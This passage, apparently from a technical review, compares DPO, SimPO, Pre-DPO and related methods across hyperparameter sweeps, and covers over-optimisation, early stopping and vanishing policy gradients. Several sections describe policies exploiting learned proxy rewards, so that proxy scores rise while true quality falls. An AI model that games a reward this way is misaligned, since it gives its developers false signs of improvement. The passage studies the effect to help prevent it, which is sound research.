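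The methods performed similarly at their best settings. DPO's answers beat the supervised model's in 60.7% of comparisons, against about 62% for length-normalised DPO and 64% for SimPO. DPO fell behind at settings further from the best, and many of its runs failed to improve on the supervised model. DPO beat SimPO in 47.5% of comparisons with their best runs and 44.3% with their 75th-percentile runs. Ahrabian and colleagues call DPO's drop sharp, though its win rate against SimPO fell by only about three points.

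Part of the difference in robustness may come from the ranges of β that Ahrabian and colleagues searched. DPO's β ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50. For length-normalised DPO it ran from 1.0 to 3.5, which corresponds to 0.008 to 0.03 at 120 tokens, the average length of the best DPO model's answers. Only the DPO grid therefore included values at which a pair saturates after a few nats. The choice wasn't arbitrary, since the researchers widened each range until the results levelled off or varied wildly, but the two distributions measure sensitivity over different ranges.

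### Later sweeps

The clearest separation of the two settings comes from a study of school and competition mathematics. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using four ways of generating the solutions and between 1,100 and 1,600 pairs for each. They ran DPO at eight combinations of learning rate and β and reported the best of five epochs. On their own dataset, in which the model first lists several approaches and then follows each one, accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark was as follows (the untrained model scored 76.1%):

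| Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 77.5% | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| 0.0000003 | 79.2% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| 0.0000005 | 81.2% | – | – |
| 0.0000007 | 80.5% | – | – |

Changing the learning rate moves accuracy by 3.7 points, while changing β moves it by at most 1.0. Accuracy varies across β values by 0.4 points at the lowest learning rate and 1.0 at the next, as one would expect if pairs saturate only once the policy has moved far enough. However, with 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the effect of β could be chance.

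Dokmeci and colleagues conclude that 0.01 was consistently the best β. The evidence is weak, because they tried the two highest learning rates only with that value. On MATH, a harder benchmark, one of the four datasets gave its best result with a β of 0.05.

The data also determined whether the learning rate mattered. On each of the other three datasets, all eight combinations of learning rate and β gave GSM8K scores within 1.8 points of one another, and scores across the three ranged from 75.8% to 77.8%. None of the combinations made up for less useful pairs.

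In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the best learning rate and β for each of four starting models. They fixed the learning rate at 0.0000006 and tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1, then tried more learning rates with the two best β values. The "base" models had received only supervised fine-tuning on a public dataset, while the "Instruct" models had been through their developers' full training.

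| Starting model | Best β | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.005 | 0.000001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.05 | 0.0000006 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 0.005 | 0.0000008 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.01 | 0.0000005 |

Both base models did best with the smallest β in the grid, so an even smaller one might have been better. They also did best with higher learning rates than the Instruct models did, which fits the idea that they needed to change more during training.

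The best β shifted again, to between 0.05 and 0.2, when Pan and colleagues changed only the reference model. Their method, Pre-DPO, uses a first round of preference training to produce a "guiding" reference model, then restarts from the original model for a second round. The best β probably shifted because the policy now starts behind its reference model on most pairs. If it's 40 nats behind, σ(−m) is 0.55 at β = 0.005, close to the usual 0.5, but 0.88 at β = 0.05. With a small β, the guiding model would have almost no influence on which pairs training emphasises.

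Khorasani and colleagues ran the most recent grid, varying the learning rate and the number of steps on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They used two losses of their own, not plain DPO. Both losses divide the policy's margin by a learned number for each prompt and subtract an extra margin that is larger when annotators stated a stronger preference. One loss subtracts after dividing, and the other subtracts before. The table shows win rates against a fixed DPO model on 224 prompts.

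| Learning rate | Subtract after, 52 steps | Subtract after, 104 steps | Subtract before, 52 steps | Subtract before, 104 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 54.7% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 60.3% |
| 0.000002 | 56.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 53.1% |
| 0.000005 | 55.4% | 54.7% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The figures span ten points, but each has a 95% interval of more than six points either way. There's also no consistent pattern. For the second loss, doubling the steps helped at the lowest and highest learning rates and hurt at the one in between. Each cell is a single run with the same random seed, so the grid can rule out a very large effect of the learning rate but not a moderate one.

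Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that β and the learning rate barely affected accuracy. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Across three values of β from 0.1 to 0.5, accuracy stayed between 89.69% and 89.75%. A learning rate of 0.00002 gave 89.61%, against 89.75% at 0.000005. The supervised model they started from had scored 89.87%.

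### Why the sweeps disagree

GPT-2's task explains most of Feng and Yang's result. The model chooses between two labels, and the loss has no reference model, so the log-ratio is just the correct label's logit minus the wrong one's, d. The preference loss is then −log σ(βd), while the ordinary supervised loss is −log σ(d). Both fall as d grows, with β changing only the scale, and earlier training had already nearly minimised the supervised loss. Likelihood displacement can't occur because lowering the wrong label's probability must raise the right one's. None of this carries over to written answers, where a policy can shift probability to thousands of other responses.

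The experiments also differ in how far the optimiser could move the weights. With 283,000 pairs and batches of 128, one epoch for GPT-2 takes about 2,200 steps. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so even the lowest learning rate allows a movement of about 0.011 per epoch. In the shortest Llama 3.2 1B run, the equivalent limit is 0.00005. If a model starts near its best score and its weights can move far enough, it should reach a similar score at any reasonable learning rate. A model that starts well below its best score and trains for few steps should benefit from a higher learning rate, as Llama 3.1 8B did on the most useful mathematics data.

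Reporting only each run's best epoch makes the differences between learning rates look smaller, because a run with too high a rate can score well early and then deteriorate. Dokmeci and colleagues found such cases with SimPO. On one dataset, its best epoch scored 77.6% on GSM8K, but the average over all five epochs was 53.0%, so a developer who stopped at the wrong epoch would have judged that setting a failure.

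### Letting the training process choose β

If the best β depends on the model, the data and the reference model, it's tempting to let the training software adjust it. β-DPO, a method from 2024, does this for each batch. In the version that Khorasani and colleagues implemented, the coefficient is

$$\beta_t = \max\big\{0.001,\; 0.05\,[1 + 0.2\,(\bar A - M)]\big\},$$

where $\bar A$ is the average growth in the log-ratio over a selected 80% of the batch and $M$ is a running average of such growth over earlier batches. The idea is to hold the policy back more on batches where the log-ratios have already grown a lot.

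β-DPO's results varied widely across datasets and models. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, it beat ordinary DPO in 57.6% of comparisons with Llama 3.2 1B. On the larger HelpSteer3, it won about 25% with the same model and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers became more than twice as long as DPO's. The way the formula sets β may be one cause. A batch 5 nats above the running average gets a β of 0.1, while a batch 5 nats below gets the minimum of 0.001. Because β scales the gradient, that scale can change a hundredfold between batches, and Adam only cancels a constant rescaling. Nobody has tested this explanation, and an error in the reimplementation is also possible. β-DPO also replaces β with another setting that needs tuning, the coefficient shown here as 0.2. Khorasani and colleagues did tune it, but 0.2 was the smallest of the three values they tried, so a gentler adjustment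 might have worked.

Their own method adjusts β more cautiously. It divides β by a number between 0.5 and 2 that a small network predicts from the prompt, and it keeps the average adjustment at one. They fit this network before the final training run using five auxiliary models, which adds a lot of computation. In the cleanest test, two Llama 3.1 8B models used the same length normalisation and preference-strength margins, but only one used the learned adjustment. That model won 57.7% of direct comparisons on 800 prompts (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%).

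The adjustment was motivated by the idea of recognising uncertain preferences, but it's less clear that it works that way. In another version, a network predicted how much annotators disagreed, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with actual disagreement. The resulting policy still beat DPO in 56.0% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 54.4% on another. Gains of this size can evidently arise without useful information about the annotators.

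Choosing β by minimising the loss can be misleading, as an earlier attempt by Khorasani and colleagues shows. They trained the policy and the adjustment together, without fixing the average. The network soon predicted values close to the maximum of 2 for nearly every prompt. Most pairs had not yet reached their required margin, so dividing the shortfall by a larger number reduced the loss without improving the policy. The model won 52.6% of comparisons with an unadjusted version, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

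Liao and colleagues leave β fixed and adapt the required margin, γ, for each pair. Their method, RMiPO, measures how much more likely each response is with the prompt than without it. If this measure is much higher for the chosen response, γ shrinks towards a minimum, and if it is higher for the rejected one, γ stays at its maximum. They report better results than existing methods and 15–20% lower training costs. But a developer still has to choose β and the minimum and maximum of γ.

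### Whether gains survive equal tuning

New methods usually beat DPO in the papers that introduce them. Ahrabian and colleagues criticise a common practice behind such results, in which researchers tune the new method but leave the baseline at its default settings.

Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even if none of them is really better. If every setting has the same true quality and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 5 scores will be about 1.2 points above the true value on average, and the best of 24 about 1.9 points above. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 5 method-specific combinations for DPO and 24 for SimPO, so even their comparison of best runs slightly favours SimPO.

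SimPO is a useful test case because several teams have compared it with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Source | Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% |
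| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 51.7% |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16.4% | 15.3% |

When Pan and colleagues gave SimPO and DPO the same two-stage search, SimPO kept its advantage on base models but lost it on Instruct models. They suspect the data are responsible, since the Instruct models generated their own chosen and rejected responses, which were closer in length and so left less for length normalisation to correct. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it uses a different judge. In the same experiments, with a reward model judging answers to HelpSteer3 prompts, SimPO beat DPO in 58.9% to 61.0% of comparisons, so the choice of judge can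 reverse the order of the two methods.

Pre-DPO's advantage over DPO is harder to attribute to tuning. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Pre-DPO scored 39.3%, compared with 36.3% for tuned DPO and 35.2% for DPO with a second epoch, which takes about as much compute as Pre-DPO's two rounds.

Khorasani and colleagues' best method beat DPO in 65.3% of comparisons on 800 prompts that they hadn't used to select it, and scored 21.6% on AlpacaEval against DPO's 16.4%. They searched nine combinations of learning rate and margin for their own losses and eight combinations for SimPO, but kept DPO at a learning rate of 0.000001 and a β of 0.05. Those values are sensible, and in their own search Pan and colleagues selected the same β for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. But they selected a β one-fifth as large for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so tuning DPO could remove some of the lead. The learned adjustment's 57.7% win rate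 over the constant one is smaller but more trustworthy, because both models used the same learning rate, β and number of steps.

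## What happens when training runs for more steps?

Doubling the number of steps had no consistent effect in Khorasani and colleagues' grid, but those runs lasted at most 104 steps. Over a longer run, developers can track the loss on the training pairs, the loss on held-out pairs, and the quality of answers sampled from the policy, usually measured as a win rate. The training loss tends to fall throughout the run. The held-out loss and the win rate often improve at first and then get worse, and one can start to worsen before the other.

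During the first epoch, every batch contains pairs the model hasn't trained on yet, so the loss on each batch is a fair estimate of the held-out loss. From the second epoch on, the pairs repeat, and the model can lower its training loss by memorising them.

The held-out loss can then rise even if the model ranks as many held-out pairs correctly as before. The table is for a hypothetical model that ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with margins of the same size on the pairs it gets right and wrong.

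| Size of the margins | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.727 | 70% |
| 5 | 1.507 | 70% |

The loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, where σ(m) is 0.7 and the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Widening the margin further raises the loss on incorrectly ranked pairs more than it lowers it on correctly ranked ones.

The quality of sampled answers depends largely on responses that are not in any preference pair, so it can start to fall before or after the held-out loss starts to rise. In InstructGPT's supervised stage, human ratings kept improving long after the held-out loss had started to rise. In preference training, quality has started to fall before the loss rose in some cases and after it in others.

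### Reward models and the one-epoch rule

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model for a single epoch at a learning rate of 0.000009. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but when they trained for several epochs, the model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly got worse.

Accuracy seems to suffer less. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) usually stopped training after one or two epochs, when accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising. For one analysis it continued to five epochs, and accuracy didn't fall significantly. The datasets differ, but the two findings are compatible, because a model can become overconfident without misranking more pairs.

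Overconfidence still affects the policy. If extra epochs double every reward gap, the exponent r/β in the formula for π* doubles too, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. A developer can undo this by rescaling the rewards or raising β. Neither helps if overfitting has also changed which responses score highest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separated the effect of extra steps from that of extra data. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on its labels. They then used each proxy either to pick the best of several sampled answers or to train a model with PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. Training a proxy for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold score. Training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons,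 which takes the same number of steps, did substantially better. Overconfidence in the proxy could hardly have done harm in this test, because picking the highest-scoring sample depends only on the order of the scores, and the standard PPO runs had no KL penalty for inflated rewards to outweigh.

Later recipes mostly kept to one epoch. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained for one epoch, which was only 155 steps of 32 pairs, and longer training overfitted. *RLBFF* (2025) also trained its Bradley-Terry reward models for one epoch, because earlier papers had found overfitting beyond that. But it trained its *generative* reward models, which output their judgements as text, for three epochs. The one-epoch limit may therefore apply to a particular kind of reward model, though *RLBFF* didn't compare different numbers of epochs for either kind.

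### Win rates that peak within one DPO epoch

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints during one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 compare the policy's sampled answers to 500 training prompts with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in the run. Later, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss kept falling on both training and test pairs. A developer who stopped at the lowest held-out loss, a common rule, would have kept a worse model than an earlier checkpoint.

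The two measures parted as the weights moved further from their starting values. Distance and step count grow together in a single run, so Chen and colleagues also trained models with a modified loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + k\,c\Big]\Big).$$

Here c is the reference model's log-probability lead for the rejected response, as before, and k is the weight on that lead. Ordinary DPO has k = 1. If c is 20 nats and β is 0.1, the pair's gradient factor at the start of training is 0.88 at k = 0, 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.12 at k = 2. With a small k, the pairs that the reference model misranks therefore start with the largest gradient factors.

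Chen and colleagues tried nine values of k from 0 to 2. Among models with k of at least 1.25, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Among models whose weights had moved far from their starting values, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages writing abilities the model acquired in pre-training, but they don't test this directly. Each win rate is based on 500 answers and has a standard error of about two percentage points. Still, the result undermines ranking accuracy as a guide to quality, except near the reference model.

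A much larger set of runs shows the same reversal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained three sizes of Pythia to summarise Reddit posts, with three losses and seven values of β. They call it *over-optimisation* when true quality falls while the policy continues to improve on its training objective. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At low values of β, which constrain the policy only weakly, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of the epoch, then deteriorated as the KL divergence kept growing.

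During DPO training, neither the loss nor the share of pairs with a positive margin had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but it disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues compared only models of the same size.

IPO over-optimised less than DPO, and its largest model showed little or no decline. The third loss, SLiC, did about as badly as DPO even though it has a finite target, as IPO does, so the target alone does not explain IPO's better result. IPO may do better because it pulls a margin back when it overshoots. SLiC uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for any margin m above 1, so a pair's margin can keep growing as the model trains on other pairs.

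In these runs, win rates also rose and then fell as the chosen responses became less likely (likelihood displacement), so only a large displacement went with worse summaries. Length was not the whole problem, since a penalty on long answers changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline.

### Three epochs that helped

Zephyr, a 2023 chat model based on Mistral 7B, kept improving well after it had overfitted. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback preferences, at β = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. After one epoch, accuracy on the training pairs was perfect, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. This accuracy is almost certainly the share of pairs with a positive margin, since in other tests Zephyr gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs.

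Two more epochs made the model better:

| Training after one supervised epoch | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| One epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Three epochs of DPO (the released model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The longer run raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.5 points. Each score has a standard error of just over one point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. However, GPT-4 scored both benchmarks and also supplied the preferences in the training data. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its own judgements, so part of the gain could reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

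Zephyr's recipe also let the weights move less than its epoch count suggests. With 64,000 pairs and batches of 32, three epochs take about 6,000 steps. At an average learning rate of roughly half the peak, Adam could move each weight by about 0.0015 in total. The early peaks in Rafailov and colleagues' runs occurred under weak constraints, so they don't contradict Zephyr's results.

When Tunstall and colleagues first trained the model for more than one supervised epoch, longer DPO training made it worse. A plausible reason is Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, which is stronger after a longer supervised stage.

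### A policy gradient against a learned reward

With a policy gradient, over-optimisation is easier to see because the reward is a separate number. In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, PPO trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion. The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a formula with two constants, a and b, fits the gold score well:

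$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which means that d grew in proportion to the steps. Together, these two findings give the cost of stopping at the wrong time:

| Steps, relative to the best stopping point | Share of the maximum gain |
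|---|---|
| One quarter | 60% |
| Half | 85% |
| At the best point | 100% |
| Twice | 61% |
| 2.7 times | 0% |

Stopping at half the best number of steps loses 15% of the gain, while running for twice the best number loses 39%, so stopping early is safer when the best point is uncertain. These figures depend on a formula that Gao and colleagues don't trust near the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits DPO win rates, though a quadratic in d fits about equally well.

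Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would partly select for noise, so the gold score would rise less than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

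Reward models that were larger or trained on more data over-optimised less. Policy size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In DPO, however, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter one over-optimised less. A DPO policy acts as its own reward model, so this difference makes sense if reward quality is the limiting factor.

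### Stopping early as regularisation

*Regularisation* is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Stopping before the minimum can do this because gradient descent learns some things faster than others. If a bowl-shaped loss has curvature h along one direction, T steps at learning rate α cover a share $1 - (1 - \alpha h)^T$ of the distance to the minimum in that direction. Adding an explicit penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the starting weights would instead move the minimum to a share $h/(h + \lambda)$ of the original distance.

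| | Stopped after 20 steps at α = 0.1 | Full training with a penalty of λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep direction (h = 1) | 88% | 67% |
| Shallow direction (h = 0.01) | 2% | 2% |

With both methods, the model learns most of what it can along the steep direction and almost nothing along the shallow one. Steep directions tend to reflect patterns that many pairs share, while shallow ones are more likely to include quirks of a few pairs. This comparison is only an analogy because the DPO loss is not a simple bowl, but stopping training does limit how far the margins can grow.

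β is supposed to provide a limit too. Gao and colleagues compared the two for PPO by repeating their runs with different KL penalties. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as if they had stopped the run early, and gave no better result at any given KL divergence. It did raise the *proxy* score at a given divergence, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement that wasn't there. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

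The evidence is less direct for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that β clearly affected the KL divergence at the end of the epoch, so it limits how far the policy moves within a normal training budget. The hump appeared whether they plotted only final models or included intermediate ones. This suggests that the distance moved matters more than whether β or an early stop limited it. A stricter test would compare an early checkpoint at a small β with a finished run at a large β and the same KL divergence.

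Stopping early and raising β probably aren't interchangeable, because they favour different pairs. Models learn easy pairs first, as Gao, Li and colleagues showed, so a model that stops early misses much of what it could learn from the hard pairs. A large β makes the easy pairs saturate sooner and shifts the remaining updates towards the hard ones. Stopping early is better if the hard pairs are mislabelled or too subtle for the model, but a larger β and a longer run should do better if the model can learn something useful from them.

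*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) introduces PEPO, which uses an ensemble of models instead of a single model to judge responses more cautiously. In a toy problem with 20 possible answers, ensembles of every size tested found the best answer, but three members worked best. Larger ensembles learned more slowly, so too much caution can cause under-training.

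### When more steps are worth it

Extra epochs don't easily make up for a learning rate that is far too low. In *RLVF* (2024), which describes a method for teaching a model from written feedback, learning rates below 0.00001 never produced enough compliance with the feedback, even after several epochs. With Adam, a rate of 0.000001 would need about 50 times as many steps as the chosen rate of 0.00005 to move the weights as far, so a few more epochs would have fallen well short. At the chosen rate, extra epochs changed little and sometimes made the model apply the feedback to prompts where it didn't belong.

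Training on more data doesn't always help, even if the model sees each pair only once. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open Olmo 3 models with one epoch of DPO and tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that they did this because early stopping is important for good preference tuning. The best stopping point differed between tasks, and training beyond it hurt performance. If the learning rate decays over training, using a smaller dataset also has an advantage over keeping an early checkpoint from a long run, because the shorter run completes its decay, while the early checkpoint is saved when the steps are still large.

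No stopping point suits every task, because preference training can raise some scores while lowering others. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the DPO stage raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 43.9% to 50.6%. But it lowered the MATH score from 94.4 to 92.4 and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 77.9 to 75.9.

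A small, well-chosen dataset can match a larger one. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports DPO experiments on reasoning that used only the pairs with the largest quality difference between the two responses. Training on 1,000 such pairs improved the model, and 5,000 matched or, in some settings, beat the full set of 16,500. Because the smaller sets also contained clearer pairs, these results can't show that fewer steps are better in themselves.

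Developers cannot reliably reuse a stopping point from another model. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compares how settings rank partway through a DPO run with how they rank at the end, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Early scores helped to identify promising settings, but no fixed stopping point was reliable across model sizes and evaluation goals. On UltraFeedback, the setting with the best average across all evaluations used the highest learning rate tested, 0.000004, at every model size, and the highest β tested for all but the smallest model. A high learning rate with a high β may therefore be better than stopping early, but the true optimum is unknown because the best settings were at the edge of the tested range.

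Longer runs have tended to work better when the reward is hard to exploit. The final stage of Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning, with rewards partly from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and partly from a language model acting as judge. The developers trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps, then extended the run to 2,300 for Olmo 3.1. Performance had not levelled off when they stopped for lack of compute. Checks for correctness remain valid however far the policy has moved, unlike a learned reward, which becomes less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like the reward model's training data.

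Training for more steps makes sense if scores on newly sampled answers are still rising, or if the learning rate has kept the policy close to its starting point. It is likely to do harm once those scores start to drop, even if the training and held-out losses are both still falling. With a learned reward or a fixed set of pairs, scores can start to drop before the end of the first epoch.

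## When does the reward give a policy gradient nothing to follow?

Policy-gradient training can stall near the starting policy while the average reward is still low, well before over-optimisation sets in. The gradient for a prompt is close to zero when all the responses the policy is likely to give earn about the same reward. It is also close to zero at the optimum, so a small gradient doesn't show that training has finished.

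### One good response among many

Suppose each possible response has its own logit $z_k$, with probability $\pi_k$ and reward $r_k$, and the average reward is $V = \sum_k \pi_k r_k$. Raising one logit increases that response's probability and takes probability from all the others in proportion to their size. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k\,(r_k - V).$$

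The gradient on a response's logit is small if the response is unlikely or if its reward is close to the average. When all the likely responses have the same reward, the gradient is small on every logit, because the likely responses have rewards close to the average and the others are unlikely.

For example, suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, and all the others have a reward of 0. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the first response's logit is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. Supervised training on the same response follows the gradient of its log-probability, which is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. The policy gradient is a thousand times weaker because it weights each response by its probability.

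The table shows how much training (learning rate times number of steps) the good response needs to reach 50% probability, assuming the steps are small and only its logit changes.

| Starting probability | Policy gradient | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

These figures assume exact gradients. In practice, the software samples a few responses and estimates the gradient from them, and in a group of eight, all of them fail with probability 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, computes each advantage from the group's own rewards:

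$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If all eight rewards are equal, each advantage is zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set it to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the GRPO loss then has a gradient of exactly zero at any setting of the weights. The only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, if there is one. If each response has a 0.001 probability of success, only about one group in 125 contains a success.

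### The 2023 bound

A language model shares its weights between responses and writes them token by token, so the formula for separate logits doesn't apply directly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the average reward on a prompt $x$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}.$$

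- $L$ is the length of the response in tokens.
- $\gamma$ measures how strongly a small change in the weights can change the next-token logits, at whichever point in a response this effect is largest.
- STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the responses that the policy would give, which is the square root of the reward variance. Because of the exponent, a standard deviation 1,000 times smaller lowers the bound by a factor of 100.

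The average reward does not appear in the bound. Low variance is harmless if all the likely responses are good, but the gradient is just as small if they are all bad.

The bound is also loose. In the example with one good response, L and γ are both 1 and the standard deviation is 0.032, so the bound is about 0.6, while the true gradient is about 0.001. The bound guarantees that the gradient vanishes as the rewards become equal, but it doesn't estimate the gradient's size. PPO has a similar bound with an extra term for how far the policy has moved since it produced the samples. This term is zero at the start of each batch, so PPO's gradient at that point also vanishes as the rewards become equal.

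### Early experiments with small models

Razin and colleagues looked for affected prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They trained GPT-2 and T5-base, two small early language models, with PPO. On six datasets, the reward measured how closely the output matched a reference answer. On the seventh, IMDB, it came from a sentiment classifier.

In three datasets, including NarrativeQA (answering questions about a passage) and ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence), many prompts had a low average reward with almost no variation around it. The starting model often continued the input text, so nearly all its responses scored equally badly. The table gives average rewards on the training prompts, with these three datasets first.

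| Dataset | Starting model | PPO | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

PPO did much worse than supervised training on the three affected datasets but beat it on three of the other four. Within NarrativeQA, PPO tended to change a prompt's average reward more when that reward varied more at the start (a correlation of 0.48). For supervised training, the correlation was 0.05.

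PPO might also have failed because it never sampled a good answer. To test this, the researchers turned three classification datasets into problems with at most ten possible answers, so they could calculate the exact gradient over all answers instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then chose one label to reward. For 10% of the examples, this was a label that the first stage had made unlikely. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on these examples, but policy gradient failed to reach a high reward in 5,000 epochs. It also failed when wrong answers earned 0.5 instead of −1, which made the average reward fairly high from the start.

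### Why Adam doesn't rescue these prompts

Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves each prompt's share unchanged, as it does with preference pairs in DPO. If one prompt contributes 1 to a weight's gradient and another contributes 0.001, the second accounts for only 0.1% of the step. Adam would help if the second prompt had its own weights, but in a language model all prompts share them. If every prompt in the batch had a tiny gradient, Adam would enlarge the steps, but it would also enlarge the sampling noise. In the classification experiments, plain gradient descent did even worse than Adam, so the rescaling does seem to help a little.

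A higher learning rate has the same weakness. Razin and colleagues also tried a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the policy's distribution, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely. On NarrativeQA, none of these improved the average training reward.

| Change to PPO | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
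| Temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised training first | 0.537 |

Raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus makes unlikely responses more common, but a language model has so many possible responses that most of the extra ones it samples are useless. The learning-rate test is less conclusive, since it raised the rate at least tenfold and a smaller increase might have done less damage.

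### A short supervised stage

Supervised training works on these prompts because its gradient is large even when the policy almost never gives the right answer. Supervised training only needs to make good answers common enough for policy-gradient training to sample them. On NarrativeQA, a supervised stage with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full stage.

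The short supervised stage alone left the model noticeably behind the fully supervised one, but PPO then closed almost all of the gap. The number of prompts with little reward variation also fell considerably. These results support the idea that the supervised stage helps partly by restoring the reward gradient, not only by giving the model a better starting score.

Models that go into reinforcement learning in 2026 have usually had far more instruction training than T5-base, so they rarely continue a question instead of answering it. They can still be given problems they almost never solve. A long supervised stage could reduce reward variance again by concentrating the policy on a few nearly identical responses, but these experiments don't test that.

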